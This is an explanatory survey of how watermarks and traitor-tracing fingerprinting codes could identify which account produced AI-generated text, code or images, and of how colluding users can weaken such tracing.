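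Many scam messages are shorter than 200 tokens, but the victim of a romance scam may have weeks of conversation. If every message carries the same account number, an investigator can add up the evidence for each bit across all of them. This works only if the whole conversation came from one account, so a careful scammer has a reason to use several accounts.

### Can a watermark identify who generated a program?

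Code is harder to watermark because the model often has only one sensible choice for the next token. Even SynthID-Text's mark without a payload was barely detectable in code. MCGMark (2024), an early attempt at a mark that carries more information, aimed to make malicious code traceable. It steered the model's choice of tokens during generation and avoided places an attacker can easily change, such as comments.

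Choi, Gao and Duan (2026), in *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, avoid the shortage of choice by changing the program after the model has finished it. Their software makes two kinds of change to Python code, neither of which alters what the program does. It can write a variable's name in any of four styles, such as `num_val` or `NumVal`, which gives two bits. It can also swap equivalent expressions, such as `a < b` and `b > a`, using eight such pairs, and each choice between the two forms gives one bit.

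The payload is 24 bits, and the software adds at least eight more to correct errors. A secret key determines which bit each place in the program carries. A typical file of about 94 lines has room for 64 bits, so each of the 32 bits appears about twice. Earlier schemes that also worked on finished code carried no more than four bits, enough for 16 identities, so one of these schemes had a one-in-16 chance of finding any given identity in unmarked code.

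Choi and colleagues recovered the payload from all 1,750 unedited files in their tests, including programs by GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, and never found one in an unmarked file. All the marked files were still valid Python, though that does not prove they behaved as before. The payload was a four-character model name, such as "gpt4", but the same 24 bits could give each of 16.8 million customers a unique number.

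How well the mark survives depends mainly on the length of the program. After eight variables were renamed, the software recovered the payload from only 1.6% of files of about 40 lines, but from 97.6% of files of about 94 lines, which had room for more error correction. When Choi and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the places that carried the mark, they recovered the payload from 9.8% of the shortest files and 94.1% of the longest, which averaged 463 lines. Expressions like `a + b` were the weakest of the eight kinds that carry the mark, because they are so common. When the researchers reversed the order in every expression of this kind, recovery ranged from 29.9% to 81.6%, depending on the length of the file and the amount of error correction.

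This mark is also easier to notice than one in prose, because few programmers would mix four naming styles in one file. Anyone who changed the names to a single style would erase much of the payload, even without knowing it was there. Rewriting the program with another AI model can remove all of it. Choi and colleagues prove that if the second model works only from what the program does, not how it is written, the chance of recovering the right payload is about one in 16.8 million, the same as guessing.

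## What can colluding users do, and what does the theory of traitor tracing guarantee?

A number hidden in a text identifies one account if the whole text came from that account. If several users mix their outputs, the number an investigator reads may belong to none of them. Researchers worked on this problem long before chatbots existed, because film distributors and broadcasters faced it.

Cohen and colleagues describe the standard example. A distributor sends a film to several reviewers before its release and hides a different string in each copy, one letter per scene. If a copy leaks, the distributor reads the string and looks up the reviewer. Laarhoven and de Weger (2013) note in *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* that about log₂ *n* scenes are enough to find a single leaker among *n* reviewers when each scene has two versions, one for 0 and one for 1. For a million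 reviewers, that is 20 scenes.

Two reviewers who work together can compare their copies to find the scenes that differ, then splice together a new version. Two random 20-bit strings differ in about ten places, so the pair can make 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different films. Two of these are the copies they already had. Nearly all of the other 1,022 would lead the distributor to an innocent reviewer, because a million reviewers use about 95% of all 20-bit strings.

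The trick is much older than digital film. Huang and Moulin (2010), in *On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games*, mention that people once marked each copy of a logarithm table with different errors in unimportant decimal places. Anyone with several copies could compare them and correct the errors.

### The marking assumption

In *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, Boneh and Shaw (1998) looked for a set of strings, one for each user, that would make this kind of splicing traceable. Such a set is called a fingerprinting code. It should let a distributor who finds a spliced copy name at least one of the people who made it.

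Proofs about such a code require an assumption about what colluders can do. Under Boneh and Shaw's marking assumption, wherever all the colluders' strings have the same bit, the pirate copy has that bit too, because the colluders can't find those positions by comparing their copies. Wherever their strings differ, they can choose either bit.

Colluders with strings *x*₁, …, *x*_c can make any string *y* in which each bit *y*ᵢ matches the *i*-th bit of at least one of their strings. If their strings differ at *d* positions, they can make 2^*d* strings.

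The colluders might also blank out a scene instead of choosing a version of it. Blayer and Tassa argue in *Improved Versions of Tardos’ Fingerprinting Scheme* that this gains colluders little when there are only two versions, because they already hold both and removing a mark usually damages the copy. Some codes also still work when colluders erase a limited share of the bits, and Cohen and colleagues use one of these.

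Whether the assumption holds depends on how well the distributor hides the marks. A film pirate who can't see a mark will probably leave it alone. But someone who rewrites every sentence of a text may destroy marks without noticing them, so a guarantee against splicing doesn't cover paraphrasing.

### Why no accusation can be certain

Boneh and Shaw showed that no code with two versions of each scene can identify a colluder with certainty, even if there are only three users and at most two of them collude. The table shows three users' strings and the string made up of their majority bit at each position.

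| User | String |
|---|---|
| A | 0 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 |
| B | 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 0 |
| C | 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 |
| Majority | 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 |

Any two of the three users can make the majority string. Where their bits agree, their shared bit is the majority bit, because two of the three users have it. Where their bits differ, the marking assumption lets them write either one, so they can choose the majority bit.

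If the distributor finds this string and accuses A, B or C, it may be wrong, because the other two could have made the string on their own. The argument holds for strings of any length, however the distributor chose them.

But A and B do not know C's string, so they have to guess the majority bit at every position where their own bits differ. In the table they differ at four positions, so they have a one-in-16 chance of producing the majority string. If they differed at 30 positions, the chance would be about one in a billion. A distributor that picks long strings at random and keeps them secret can therefore hope to make the error very small, though never zero.

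Adding more versions of each scene could help. Blayer and Tassa cite a proof that tracing with certainty requires more versions than colluders, so with ten colluders, every marked scene would need at least 11 versions.

A distributor that accepts some error can set separate limits on the chance of accusing an innocent user and the chance of missing a pirate. Blayer and Tassa consider a false accusation much worse, because pirates tend to leak again. Even if three leaks in four went untraced, the distributor would catch someone after four leaks on average.

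### How Tardos's code works

Boneh and Shaw's code needs strings whose length grows with the fourth power of the number of colluders. Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, shortened the strings to roughly the square root of that length by making them more random.

The distributor first fixes three numbers: the number of users *n*, the largest coalition it wants to be able to trace *c*, and the total risk of a false accusation that it will accept ε. It also calculates *k* = ln(*n*/ε), rounded up. The code then works as follows:

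1. Each string has 100*c*²*k* bits.
2. For each position, the distributor draws a secret bias *p* between 0 and 1. It picks a random angle between 0° and 90°, leaving out a sliver at each end, and squares its sine. This produces many biases near 0 or 1. About 41% of them are below 0.1 or above 0.9.
3. For each user, the distributor writes a 1 at that position with probability *p* and a 0 otherwise.
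4. When a pirate copy turns up, the distributor looks at the positions where it has a 1. A user who also has a 1 there gains √((1 − *p*)/*p*) points. A user who has a 0 loses √(*p*/(1 − *p*)) points.
5. The distributor accuses every user whose total is more than 20*ck*.

The scoring gives more weight to rare matches. If *p* is 0.01, only about one user in a hundred has a 1 at that position, so a 1 in the pirate copy is strong evidence against those few. Each of them gains about 10 points, and everyone else loses 0.1. If *p* is 0.5, a match adds one point and a mismatch subtracts one. If *p* is 0.99, a match adds only 0.1, but the few users with a 0 lose about 10.

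### Why the innocent stay below the threshold

The colluders have never seen an innocent user's string, so the pirate copy does not depend on it. At each position that counts, the innocent user's score rises by √((1 − *p*)/*p*) with probability *p* and falls by √(*p*/(1 − *p*)) with probability 1 − *p*. The change has mean zero and variance 1, so after *m* such positions the total is typically within about √*m* of zero.

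For a million users, a one-in-a-million risk and up to ten colluders, *k* is 28 and the strings are 280,000 bits long. An innocent user's total typically stays within about 530 points of zero, and the threshold is 5,600.

Tardos's proof turns this into an exact bound. Let *S* be an innocent user's total and let α be 1/(10*c*). The average of e^(α*S*) is at most e^(α²*m*), which equals e^*k*. *S* passes the threshold of 20*ck* only if e^(α*S*) exceeds e^(2*k*). A positive quantity with an average of at most e^*k* exceeds e^(2*k*) with probability at most e^(−*k*), which is no more than ε/*n*. Summed over all *n* users, the risk that any innocent user passes the threshold is at most ε.

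### Why at least one colluder goes over it

The way the distributor draws the biases prevents the colluders from keeping their scores low through their choice of bits. Whichever bits they choose, the positions where their strings differ add nothing, on average, to their combined score, apart from a small correction for the slivers left out in step 2.

To see why, suppose *x* of the *c* colluders have a 1 at some position and they write a 1 there in the pirate copy. Their combined gain, multiplied by the probability of this pattern of bits and by the density of *p*, is 1/π times the derivative of *p*^*x*(1 − *p*)^(*c* − *x*). Averaging over all biases means integrating this from *p* = 0 to *p* = 1, which gives 1/π times the difference between the values of *p*^*x*(1 − *p*)^(*c* − *x*) at the two ends. If some colluders have a 1 and others a 0, both values are zero, so the average gain is zero.

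In the remaining case, all the colluders have a 1, so they must write a 1, and they all gain points. These positions add an average of 1/π, or about 0.32, points to the colluders' combined score for each bit in the string. Over 280,000 bits this comes to about 89,000 points, so ten colluders average about 8,900 each, well above the threshold of 5,600. They can shift points from one colluder to another, but they can't all be below the average, so the distributor catches at least one.

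This also explains why the length grows with *c*². The colluders' combined score does not depend on how many there are, so each one's share shrinks in proportion to 1/*c*. That share must stand out against random variation, which grows only with the square root of the length, so twice as many colluders require a string four times as long.

### How long the strings have to be

*Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2011) proved that the constant 100 in Tardos's code length can be reduced to 23.79 for coalitions of any size. The table gives the code length under each constant for a million users and a one-in-a-million risk of accusing any innocent user.

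| Largest coalition (*c*) | Tardos's length | Laarhoven and de Weger's length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11,200 bits | about 2,700 bits |
| 10 | 280,000 bits | about 67,000 bits |
| 100 | 28 million bits | about 6.7 million bits |

Identifying a lone leaker takes only 20 bits. The shorter code length for two colluders is more than 100 times that, far beyond the few dozen bits that current watermarks can carry in 200 tokens of text. A two-hour film at 24 frames a second has 172,800 frames, so Tardos's code for ten colluders would need more than one mark per frame.

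String length depends much less on the number of users than on the number of colluders. Going from a million users to a billion makes the strings only about 25% longer. Cohen and colleagues build their collusion-resistant watermark for language models on a fingerprinting code, so the amount of text it needs also rises steeply with the number of colluders.

### Could a better code be much shorter?

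Tardos proved that growth with *c*² is unavoidable for reasonable error rates. *Lower Bounds for Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting*, by Peikert, shelat and Smith, proves a similar bound only for extremely low error rates, using an attack that extends the majority example.

Any *c* + 1 users can form *c* + 1 coalitions that each leave out one of them. At every position, a coalition can count how many of its members have a 1, then randomly write a 1 or a 0 with a probability that depends on the count. The chance of writing a 1 rises smoothly from zero when no members have a 1 to 100% when they all do. In a coalition of 20, it is 40.5% if nine members have a 1 and 50% if ten do.

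Replacing one member with another changes the count by at most one, so all these coalitions toss nearly the same coins. The coins' chances differ by at most about 2/*c*, and telling apart two coins that differ by that much takes on the order of *c*² tosses. If the strings are much shorter than that, the same pirate copy could plausibly have come from any of the coalitions, and anyone the distributor accuses is missing from one of them.

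Better codes can therefore reduce only the constant in front of *c*². Blayer and Tassa lowered this constant from 100 to 85 by tightening Tardos's proof, without changing the code. Škorić and colleagues introduced a scoring rule that also uses the positions where the pirate copy has a 0, which doubles the colluders' combined score. Laarhoven and de Weger combined this rule with Blayer and Tassa's analysis and lowered the constant to 23.79. For very large coalitions, the constant in their proof falls to π²/2, or about 4.93.

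Huang and Moulin and, independently, Amiri and Tardos showed that the lowest possible constant for large coalitions is 2. *Asymptotics of Fingerprinting and Group Testing* (Laarhoven, 2014) describes a scoring rule that reaches this limit while scoring users one at a time, which keeps the computation manageable. With a constant of 2, a code for 100 colluders would need about 560,000 bits.

Laarhoven also finds that the best attack for large coalitions is to pick a colluder at random for each position and copy that person's bit. Colluders who splice their copies without a plan do something close to this. Taking a majority vote works badly against a distributor that expects it, because a code designed for that attack needs a length of only about π*c* ln(*n*/ε), or roughly 8,800 bits for 100 colluders. A distributor that does not know which attack to expect has to design its code for the best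 one.

Experiments suggest that shorter strings often work in practice. In Blayer and Tassa's simulations, a constant below 8 was usually enough, even against the colluders' best strategy. *NCorr-FP* (2025), which describes a way of marking data sets, tested much shorter Tardos codes under three attacks. With 256 bits, the software reliably identified two colluders. With 128 bits, one of the attacks reduced the precision to 90%, so about one accusation in ten was false. With five colluders, even 1,024 bits led to errors. Such tests show how a code usually performs, but a provider that wants to limit the chance of a false accusation to one in a million still has to rely on a proof.

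### Only one colluder

Tardos's code guarantees that the distributor will probably catch at least one colluder, and no code can guarantee more. As Cohen and colleagues point out, the colluders can always leak one of their copies unedited, and that copy contains no trace of the other colluders. Huang and Moulin prove more generally that, under the marking assumption, no code can reliably identify the whole coalition against every attack.

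The prospects of catching every colluder are better if they share the risk equally. Laarhoven expects a somewhat longer code to be enough in that case, but leaves the proof open. Jiang, Wen and Cheng (2025), in *On Anti-collusion Codes for Averaging Attack in Multimedia Fingerprinting*, prove that every colluder can be identified if they simply average their copies, as they can with pictures.

### What happens if the coalition is too large?

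The distributor has to choose *c* when it issues the strings, before it knows who will collude. If more than *c* users collude, the distributor may catch nobody, but Blayer and Tassa stress that Tardos's bound on false accusations holds for coalitions of any size. The proof assumes only that the colluders do not know the innocent user's string. It would fail if someone stole the distributor's list of strings, because the thief could then put an innocent user's string into a pirate copy.

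The chance of catching someone falls gradually as a coalition grows beyond the size the code was designed for. With a code designed for ten colluders, a coalition of 12 would still average about 7,400 points each, above the threshold of 5,600. Thirty colluders who shared the risk equally would have about 3,000 each and would probably all escape.

### Accounts, not people

The number *c* counts copies, not people. Laarhoven and de Weger say that a "user" in their model is one marked copy, and that a person with several copies counts as several users. If each account has its own string, one person with ten accounts counts as a coalition of ten.

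This matters less for films, because the distributor decides who gets a copy, and a reviewer would have trouble obtaining 100 copies. Online accounts are much easier to get, and some operators run networks of fake ones. If a scammer goes from ten accounts to 100, the provider needs strings 100 times as long. Peikert and colleagues considered Boneh and Shaw's codes too long to be practical on the internet, where they thought file-sharing services could bring together 100 or more colluders.

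Even a successful trace may identify only one of the scammer's accounts. That may be enough if its payment details lead to the person behind all of them. But if the account is in a false name, the provider can close it and the scammer will still have the rest.

### Tracing keys instead of content

The term "traitor tracing" comes from pay television. A broadcaster encrypts its signal and gives each customer a decoder with a personal selection of decryption keys. Several customers may combine their keys to build a pirate decoder, and the broadcaster wants to know whose keys it contains. But if a customer records a programme and passes on the recording, it contains no keys to trace. A chatbot's messages are like the recording, because an investigator has only the finished text.

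Keys are in some ways easier to trace than films, because it is much easier to generate many random keys than to make many versions of a scene that look the same to a viewer. Blayer and Tassa describe an early pay-TV scheme that has 4*c* versions of the key at each position, where *c* is the number of colluders. For ten colluders, a million users and a one-in-a-million chance of error, it needs 40 versions but only about 530 positions.

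A pirate decoder also has to work, so an investigator can run tests on it. Maitra and Wu's *Traceable PRFs* uses this to trace keys for pseudorandom functions. These functions are basic components of encryption, and their outputs look random to anyone without the key. Each user gets a string from a fingerprinting code and a key with one component for each bit of the string. A pirate program works only if it has every component, so an investigator can test it for each component in turn and recover a string.

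Where all the colluders have the same bit, they hold only one version of that component and can't produce the other. The cryptography therefore enforces the marking assumption, whereas with a film the assumption holds only if nobody notices or damages the marks. Maitra and Wu's scheme is secure no matter how many keys the colluders combine, but the keys get longer as the number of users grows.

Some key-sharing systems also make it possible to identify more than one culprit. In a threshold system, *n* parties each hold a share of a decryption key, and any *t* of them can decrypt a message together. Building a pirate decoder takes at least *t* shares, so at least *t* parties must have contributed, yet many existing schemes identify only one. In *Catching Many Traitors in Threshold Traitor Tracing*, Boneh, Partap and Zhandry (2026) present a scheme that can identify *t* of them, using encrypted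 messages whose size grows with *t*². They also prove that identifying all but a fixed number of the *t* with any existing tracing technique requires encrypted messages whose size grows at least in proportion to *t*.

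## Can collusion-resistant tracing be built into a language model?

A fingerprinting code supplies a string for each user, which a film distributor can hide in a film's scenes. A chatbot's answer has no such fixed parts, and its user can cut it, reorder it and combine it with other answers. *Enhancing Watermarked Language Models to Identify Users* (2024), by Cohen and colleagues, describes a way to hide such a string in text. The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025. Its proof covers colluding users who send as many prompts as they like, but an investigator may need millions of words of text even when only two users out of a million collude.

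### Two keys for every position

The scheme builds on a zero-bit watermark, the kind that shows only whether a particular key was in use. The watermark must be undetectable, which means that nobody without the key can tell marked text from the model's ordinary output. The provider also needs a fingerprinting code that gives each account a string of *L* bits. The scheme then works as follows:

1. The provider generates two secret keys for each position in the string, one for 0 and one for 1. The same 2*L* keys serve all accounts.
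2. When an account requests text, the software picks a position at random and looks up the account's bit there. It marks the next block of text with the key for that bit, then picks another position at random for the following block, and so on.
3. To read a suspect text, the software tests all 2*L* keys. If it finds the mark of only one key for a position, it writes down that key's bit. If it finds neither, it leaves a gap. If it finds both, more than one account contributed, and it can write down either bit.
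4. The fingerprinting code's tracing procedure compares the resulting string with the accounts' strings and names any account that matches too well for chance.

Suppose an account has the string 0110 and the software happens to pick positions 3, 1, 3 and 4 for four blocks. It marks them with the keys for 1, 0, 1 and 0. An investigator reads "0 ? 1 0" because no block carried position 2.

Having two keys for each position makes the scheme resistant to collusion. If all the colluders have a 0 at position 7, the software never used that position's 1-key for any of them. None of the text they received carries that key's mark, so they can't produce the mark by cutting and pasting. The string the investigator reads therefore obeys the marking assumption: where the colluders' strings agree, it has their shared bit or a gap. With a film, this assumption depends on pirates not noticing the marks,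 but here it follows from a property of the watermark that *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) calls soundness, which means that text produced independently of a key has a negligible chance of triggering that key's detector.

The same marks also work for ordinary detection. A match with any of the 2*L* keys shows that the provider's model was involved, so one surviving block is enough.

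### What is a block?

A block is a stretch of the model's output with enough entropy for the zero-bit watermark to be detectable. Christ and colleagues measure this as empirical entropy, the text's surprisal in bits, which is higher when the words are less likely. Ten even choices between two words give 10 bits. The number of words in a block therefore depends on how predictable the text is. A few paragraphs of fiction may contain several blocks, while a recital of the Gettysburg Address contains none, however long it runs.

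Users usually edit the text they receive, so the scheme also needs a rule for when an edited block still counts. Cohen and colleagues say that a text approximates a block if it contains a passage close enough to the original, where the required closeness depends on the zero-bit watermark. Christ and colleagues' detector works on any unbroken stretch with enough entropy, so with their watermark a block has to survive word for word. Other watermarks tolerate some changed words within a block.

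Cohen and colleagues call a watermark robust if it works whenever the edited text "approximates enough blocks" of the model's output. One block is enough for detection, but tracing requires many. These blocks can come from different answers and different accounts, in any order, with other material in between. Text that the colluders wrote themselves or got from another company's model doesn't count towards the total.

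This definition also let Cohen and colleagues extend earlier proofs, which covered only a user who sends one prompt and edits the answer. Real users may ask for a draft, read it, ask for a friendlier version and copy parts of both. The second prompt and the edits both depend on the first answer, so a guarantee for a single answer does not cover this case. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) makes the same distinction, explaining that a code that withstands errors introduced by someone who has seen only one output protects a watermark against someone who sends only one prompt. Cohen and colleagues proved that Christ and colleagues' watermark also survives this kind of adaptive prompting, and built their tracing scheme on that result.

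### What the theorem guarantees

With *n* users, the scheme can trace a text by up to *c* colluders once the number of surviving blocks is on the order of

*c*² log²(*c*) log(*n*) λ.

The software then identifies at least one colluder and no innocent user, except with a negligible probability that the provider controls through the security parameter λ. This holds even if the colluders choose each prompt after reading all the previous answers.

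Going from a million users to a billion increases the required text by half, but going from two colluding accounts to four multiplies it by 16.

### How much text is that?

The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so it does not give a length directly. A simpler calculation does, for a text that has to fill every position in the string. Each block lands on a random position, so some positions come up many times before others come up once. After *k* blocks, the chance that a particular position is still empty is at most e^(−*k*/*L*). With

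*k* = *L*(ln *L* + λ)

blocks, that chance is at most e^(−λ)/*L*, and the chance that any of the *L* positions is empty is at most e^(−λ). With λ = 20, this is about two in a billion.

A 20-bit string is enough to tell a million users apart if nobody colludes. Filling it takes 20 × (3.0 + 20), or about 460 blocks. At 50 tokens a block, this is 23,000 tokens, or about 17,000 English words. If two of the million users collude, Tardos's code from the previous section needs 11,200 bits, which take about 328,000 blocks, or 16 million tokens. The table shows how the length changes with the code.

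| Case, with a million users | String | Blocks | Tokens at 50 a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account, no collusion | 20 bits | 460 | 23,000 |
| Two colluders, Laarhoven and de Weger's shorter code | 2,700 bits | 75,000 | 3.8 million |
| Two colluders, Tardos's code | 11,200 bits | 328,000 | 16 million |
| Two colluders, Cohen and colleagues' simplified code length | 110,500 bits | 3.5 million | 175 million |
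| Ten colluders, Tardos's code | 280,000 bits | 9.1 million | 456 million |

Sixteen million tokens is far more than a victim of a romance scam could hand over. If the scammer ran a bot with 10,000 users, like the one Anthropic found on Telegram, the police would have to collect about 1,600 tokens of the bot's messages from every user.

The proof shows that the block counts are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. Li and colleagues point out that Cohen and colleagues' analysis does not establish the shortest possible text. Much of the length serves to make it nearly certain that every position is filled. On average, 72 blocks would fill all 20 positions, and 152 blocks, or 7,600 tokens, would do so 99% of the time. That is far more than the 200 tokens from which Janas and colleagues recovered 24 bits in 99.8% of their tests. Cohen and colleagues' scheme may get only four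 bits from a passage of that length, but Janas and colleagues' scheme has no guarantee against collusion.

Fifty tokens per block is an optimistic assumption, though. Some practical watermarks work at that length, and the strong one that Li and colleagues tested on GPT-2 could be detected almost every time from about 28 tokens, but it was not undetectable to someone without the key. For Christ and colleagues' watermark, Cohen and colleagues' proof requires a block of ℓ tokens to contain at least (8/ln 2) λ√ℓ bits of entropy. With λ = 20 and 50 tokens, this is about 1,600 bits, or more than 30 per token, while a uniformly random choice from 100,000 tokens gives only about 17. If a chatbot's writing averages 0.72 bits per token (the 0.5 nats assumed earlier), a block would have to be about 100,000 tokens long, and the 460 blocks for a single account would total about 46 million tokens.

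### Leaving gaps saves text

Most of the blocks in these calculations go towards filling the last few positions. With 11,200 positions, it takes about 26,000 blocks on average to fill 90% of them and another 85,000 to fill the rest, because by then most new blocks land on positions that are already filled.

Cohen and colleagues therefore use a fingerprinting code that still works when part of the string is missing. If a tenth of an 11,200-bit string can stay empty, about 30,000 blocks keep the chance of failure at two in a billion, compared with 328,000 for the full string. The number of blocks grows in proportion to *L*, without the factor of ln *L* + λ.

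The saving is smaller than this comparison suggests, because a code that tolerates gaps needs longer strings, which is the source of the factor of log²(*c*) in the theorem. But the code would need to tolerate gaps anyway, because a scammer can delete or rewrite some of the text, and a scheme that required every position would fail if even one were missing.

Gaps do not increase the risk of falsely accusing innocent users, because the software can treat each gap as a 0, and Tardos's original scoring rule ignores every 0 in the suspect string. If a text has too many gaps, the software names nobody, because even the colluders score below the threshold.

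### Why comparing texts reveals nothing

Film reviewers can find the marked scenes by comparing their copies, because everything else is identical. But two people who send a chatbot the same prompt get texts that differ in nearly every sentence, marked or not, because the software picks among the likely words at random. They therefore can't learn anything about the users' strings by comparing the texts.

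This is true only if the watermark is undetectable, which is a stricter requirement than preserving the model's output distribution. In the earlier weather example, "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely when averaged across all contexts. But the last four words fix the seed, so after "today was cold and" the key makes the model choose "overcast" three times in four. Someone who repeats the prompt a few hundred times may notice this bias. If the bias also depends on the account's string, users who compare their results are in the same position as the film reviewers. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) classifies several of the best-known text watermarks as detectable.

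Christ and colleagues avoid this by not reusing seeds. Their software first lets the model write without a mark while tracking the text's empirical entropy. Once the entropy is high enough, the words written so far become the seed for marking the words that follow. If the seed contains 128 bits of entropy, a user would need about 2⁶⁴ answers before two of them were likely to share a seed. A pseudorandom function uses the key and the seed to compute the numbers that pick the next words, and nobody without the key can tell these numbers from truly random ones. If a prompt allows only one answer, the entropy never gets high enough and the software adds no mark. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as most of cryptography does.

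The formula for *k* also depends on undetectability, because it assumes that the surviving blocks land on random positions. If the colluders could tell which position a block carried, they could keep only the blocks for a few positions. They might then publish 328,000 blocks and still leave most of the string empty. With an undetectable watermark, they can choose blocks by their content, but that choice is unrelated to the hidden positions. A provider that used an ordinary watermark in Cohen and colleagues' scheme would lose this part of the proof, along with the assurance that users can't notice any drop in quality.

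Colluders who can't see the marks can only mix blindly, which also makes them weaker than film pirates, who can choose which version of each differing scene to use. This may not help the provider much against many colluders, since picking a colluder at random for each position is the best attack for large coalitions, according to Laarhoven. It may matter more with two or three. Blind mixing will often leave the marks of both keys for a position in the text, which shows that the colluders' bits differ there. A standard fingerprinting code doesn't use this evidence, so a code designed for text might work with shorter strings.

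### Can an investigator trace each passage separately?

Many spliced documents can be traced without a fingerprinting code. If one account generated the first page of a report and another generated the second, an investigator can test each page separately for a watermark designed to trace single accounts. This would identify both accounts, while a fingerprinting code is only guaranteed to identify one. A chat is already divided into messages, although most are too short to trace on their own.

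The passages have to be long enough to identify an account. Under Li and colleagues' formula, identifying one of a million accounts with a one-in-a-million risk of error takes about 55 tokens, if the text has 0.5 nats of entropy per token. An investigator who doesn't know where the passages begin has to test many starting points, and each test is another chance of a false match. Allowing for this in a 10,000-token document adds about 18 tokens to the length needed. These lengths apply to unedited text whose prompt the investigator knows. The working schemes described earlier need about 200 tokens for 24 to 36 bits.

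Finely interleaving text from two accounts defeats this approach. Suppose two accounts take turns writing 20-token sentences. Any 200-token passage then contains about 100 tokens from each. The evidence adds up for bits that the two account numbers share, but it roughly cancels out where they differ, so the software's reading of those bits is close to random. Two random 24-bit numbers differ in about 12 places, so the software could read any of about 4,000 numbers, nearly all of which belong to neither account.

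Error correction can at least make the software return no match for a mixture of two accounts' strings. In Janas and colleagues' codebook, each account has a 200-bit string, and the software corrects up to 30 errors. An even mixture of two strings differs from each of them in about 50 places and from any other account's string in about 100. Both exceed 30, so the software would probably not identify any account.

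Cohen and colleagues' scheme was meant for mixed texts, but its guarantee requires pieces of a minimum length. If a block takes 50 tokens and the accounts switch every 20, no block survives and the theorem gives no guarantee. With the lengths assumed here, the scheme is most useful when each piece is longer than about 50 tokens, and so contains a block, but shorter than about 200, and so can't be traced on its own. Even then, the investigator needs a vast number of pieces.

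Such fine mixing takes some effort, because each account has to send the model the conversation so far, including the other account's sentences, for the new sentences to fit. The provider would then receive the same conversation from two accounts, and could find the link in its own records without reading any watermark.

### Searching a million accounts, or ten

Tracing takes longer as the number of users grows, because the software has to score every account. With Tardos's code for two colluders and a million users, scoring takes about 11 billion additions, which one computer can easily handle. With ten colluders and a billion users, it takes about 350 trillion. Before scoring, the software has to test two keys for every position, or 22,400 keys in the smaller case and 700,000 in the larger. These tests also have to be very reliable, because with a 1% error rate per key, an unmarked text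 would appear to match about 224 of the 22,400.

Cohen and colleagues' scheme also allows an investigator to score only named suspects. The police may suspect ten accounts because their payments lead to the same bank, or because they were all active when the scam messages went out. The software still has to read the string from the text, but then compares the string with ten accounts instead of a million. This works in Tardos's code because the limit on false accusation applies to each innocent user separately, so leaving out the other accounts does not make a wrong match with a suspect more likely.

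A short list of suspects can also reduce the amount of text needed, at least when there is no collusion. Under Li and colleagues' formula, testing ten accounts instead of a million saves about 23 of the 55 tokens, because fewer accounts could match by chance. This saving is harder to get with a fingerprinting code, because the provider has to fix the length of the strings when it issues them, before anyone knows who the suspects will be.

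If the culprit isn't on the list of suspects, the software should return no match. It would also return no match for a guilty account if the text were too short, so this result clears the suspects only if the text was long enough to identify them.

### Is there an undetectable watermark that works?

The scheme can be no more practical than the zero-bit watermark inside it. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) reported that nobody had yet validated Christ and colleagues' watermark experimentally, and that it might be hard to make practical because generating text with it was slow.

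Later undetectable watermarks mostly use pseudorandom codes, which Christ and Gunn introduced. These are error-correcting codes whose output looks random to anyone without the key. The software steers the model's choices towards a codeword, and the detector can still recognise the codeword if some of its bits are wrong. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2025) describes the first implementation of Christ and Gunn's text watermark on a real language model. The implementation proved impractical because the code could not correct enough errors for reliable detection when the model had little choice of words, and because text quality suffered badly.

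Predictable text causes this difficulty because a word the model was bound to produce can't be chosen to fit the codeword, so it matches the codeword's bit only half the time, by chance. If a code tolerates errors in up to a quarter of its bits and every choice is either completely free or completely fixed, more than half of the choices have to be free. Chatbot prose is usually much more predictable than that, so the software would have to spread each bit over many words.

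In theory, pseudorandom codes could shorten the text that tracing requires. Cohen and colleagues' scheme uses each block to carry one bit of the account's string. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) reports that some "ideal" pseudorandom codes carry a payload that grows in proportion to the length of the codeword and remain secure against users who send many prompts. Their security depends on a strong assumption about how hard it is to solve certain equations with random errors. If each block could carry ten bits of the string instead of one, a text would need roughly a tenth as many blocks. But the blocks might have to be longer, and a provider would still need a proof that the combined scheme resists collusion.

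*Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) covers the other half of Cohen and colleagues' work, the guarantees for users who send many prompts. It credits them with pointing out that earlier watermarks lacked these guarantees, and it compares a watermark with a hypothetical perfect attribution service.

Experiments on collusion are rarer than proofs about it. In *Pin It on Anyone*, Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026) tested cooperating accounts against five published multi-bit watermarks and found that comparing accounts can undermine attribution when the marks are not undetectable. Cohen and colleagues' scheme was not among the five, so the experiments do not measure how much text it would need against real colluders.

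## Can images, audio and copies of a model be traced?

A picture can hold a much longer identifier than a chat message. At the 0.72 bits of entropy per token assumed earlier, a 200-token answer has only 144 bits of entropy available to a watermark that preserves the output distribution. Even a small colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels takes up about 1.57 million bits before compression, and software can alter many of them without a visible difference. Software can also add the mark after the picture is finished, so the mark doesn't depend on how much entropy the image model's output had.

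Collusion is easier than with chatbot text, though. Two people may well have the same picture, recording or model file with different marks, which rarely happens with text, and they can blend their copies.

### How many bits fit in a picture?

InvisMark, the Microsoft watermark that Xu and colleagues describe, can hide 256 bits in a picture, made up of a 128-bit identifier, as long as the one in Paint's pictures, and an error-correcting code. The mark typically changes a pixel's value by about one step on a scale from 0 to 255. In tests on pictures from OpenAI's DALL·E 3, the software recovered the whole identifier from every unedited picture, from 99.4% after random cropping and resizing, and from 92.7% after JPEG compression, its worst result.

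The error correction makes a large difference. After JPEG compression, the software read 97.7% of the bits correctly. At that rate, if the errors were independent, it would read all 128 bits of an uncorrected identifier correctly only about 5% of the time.

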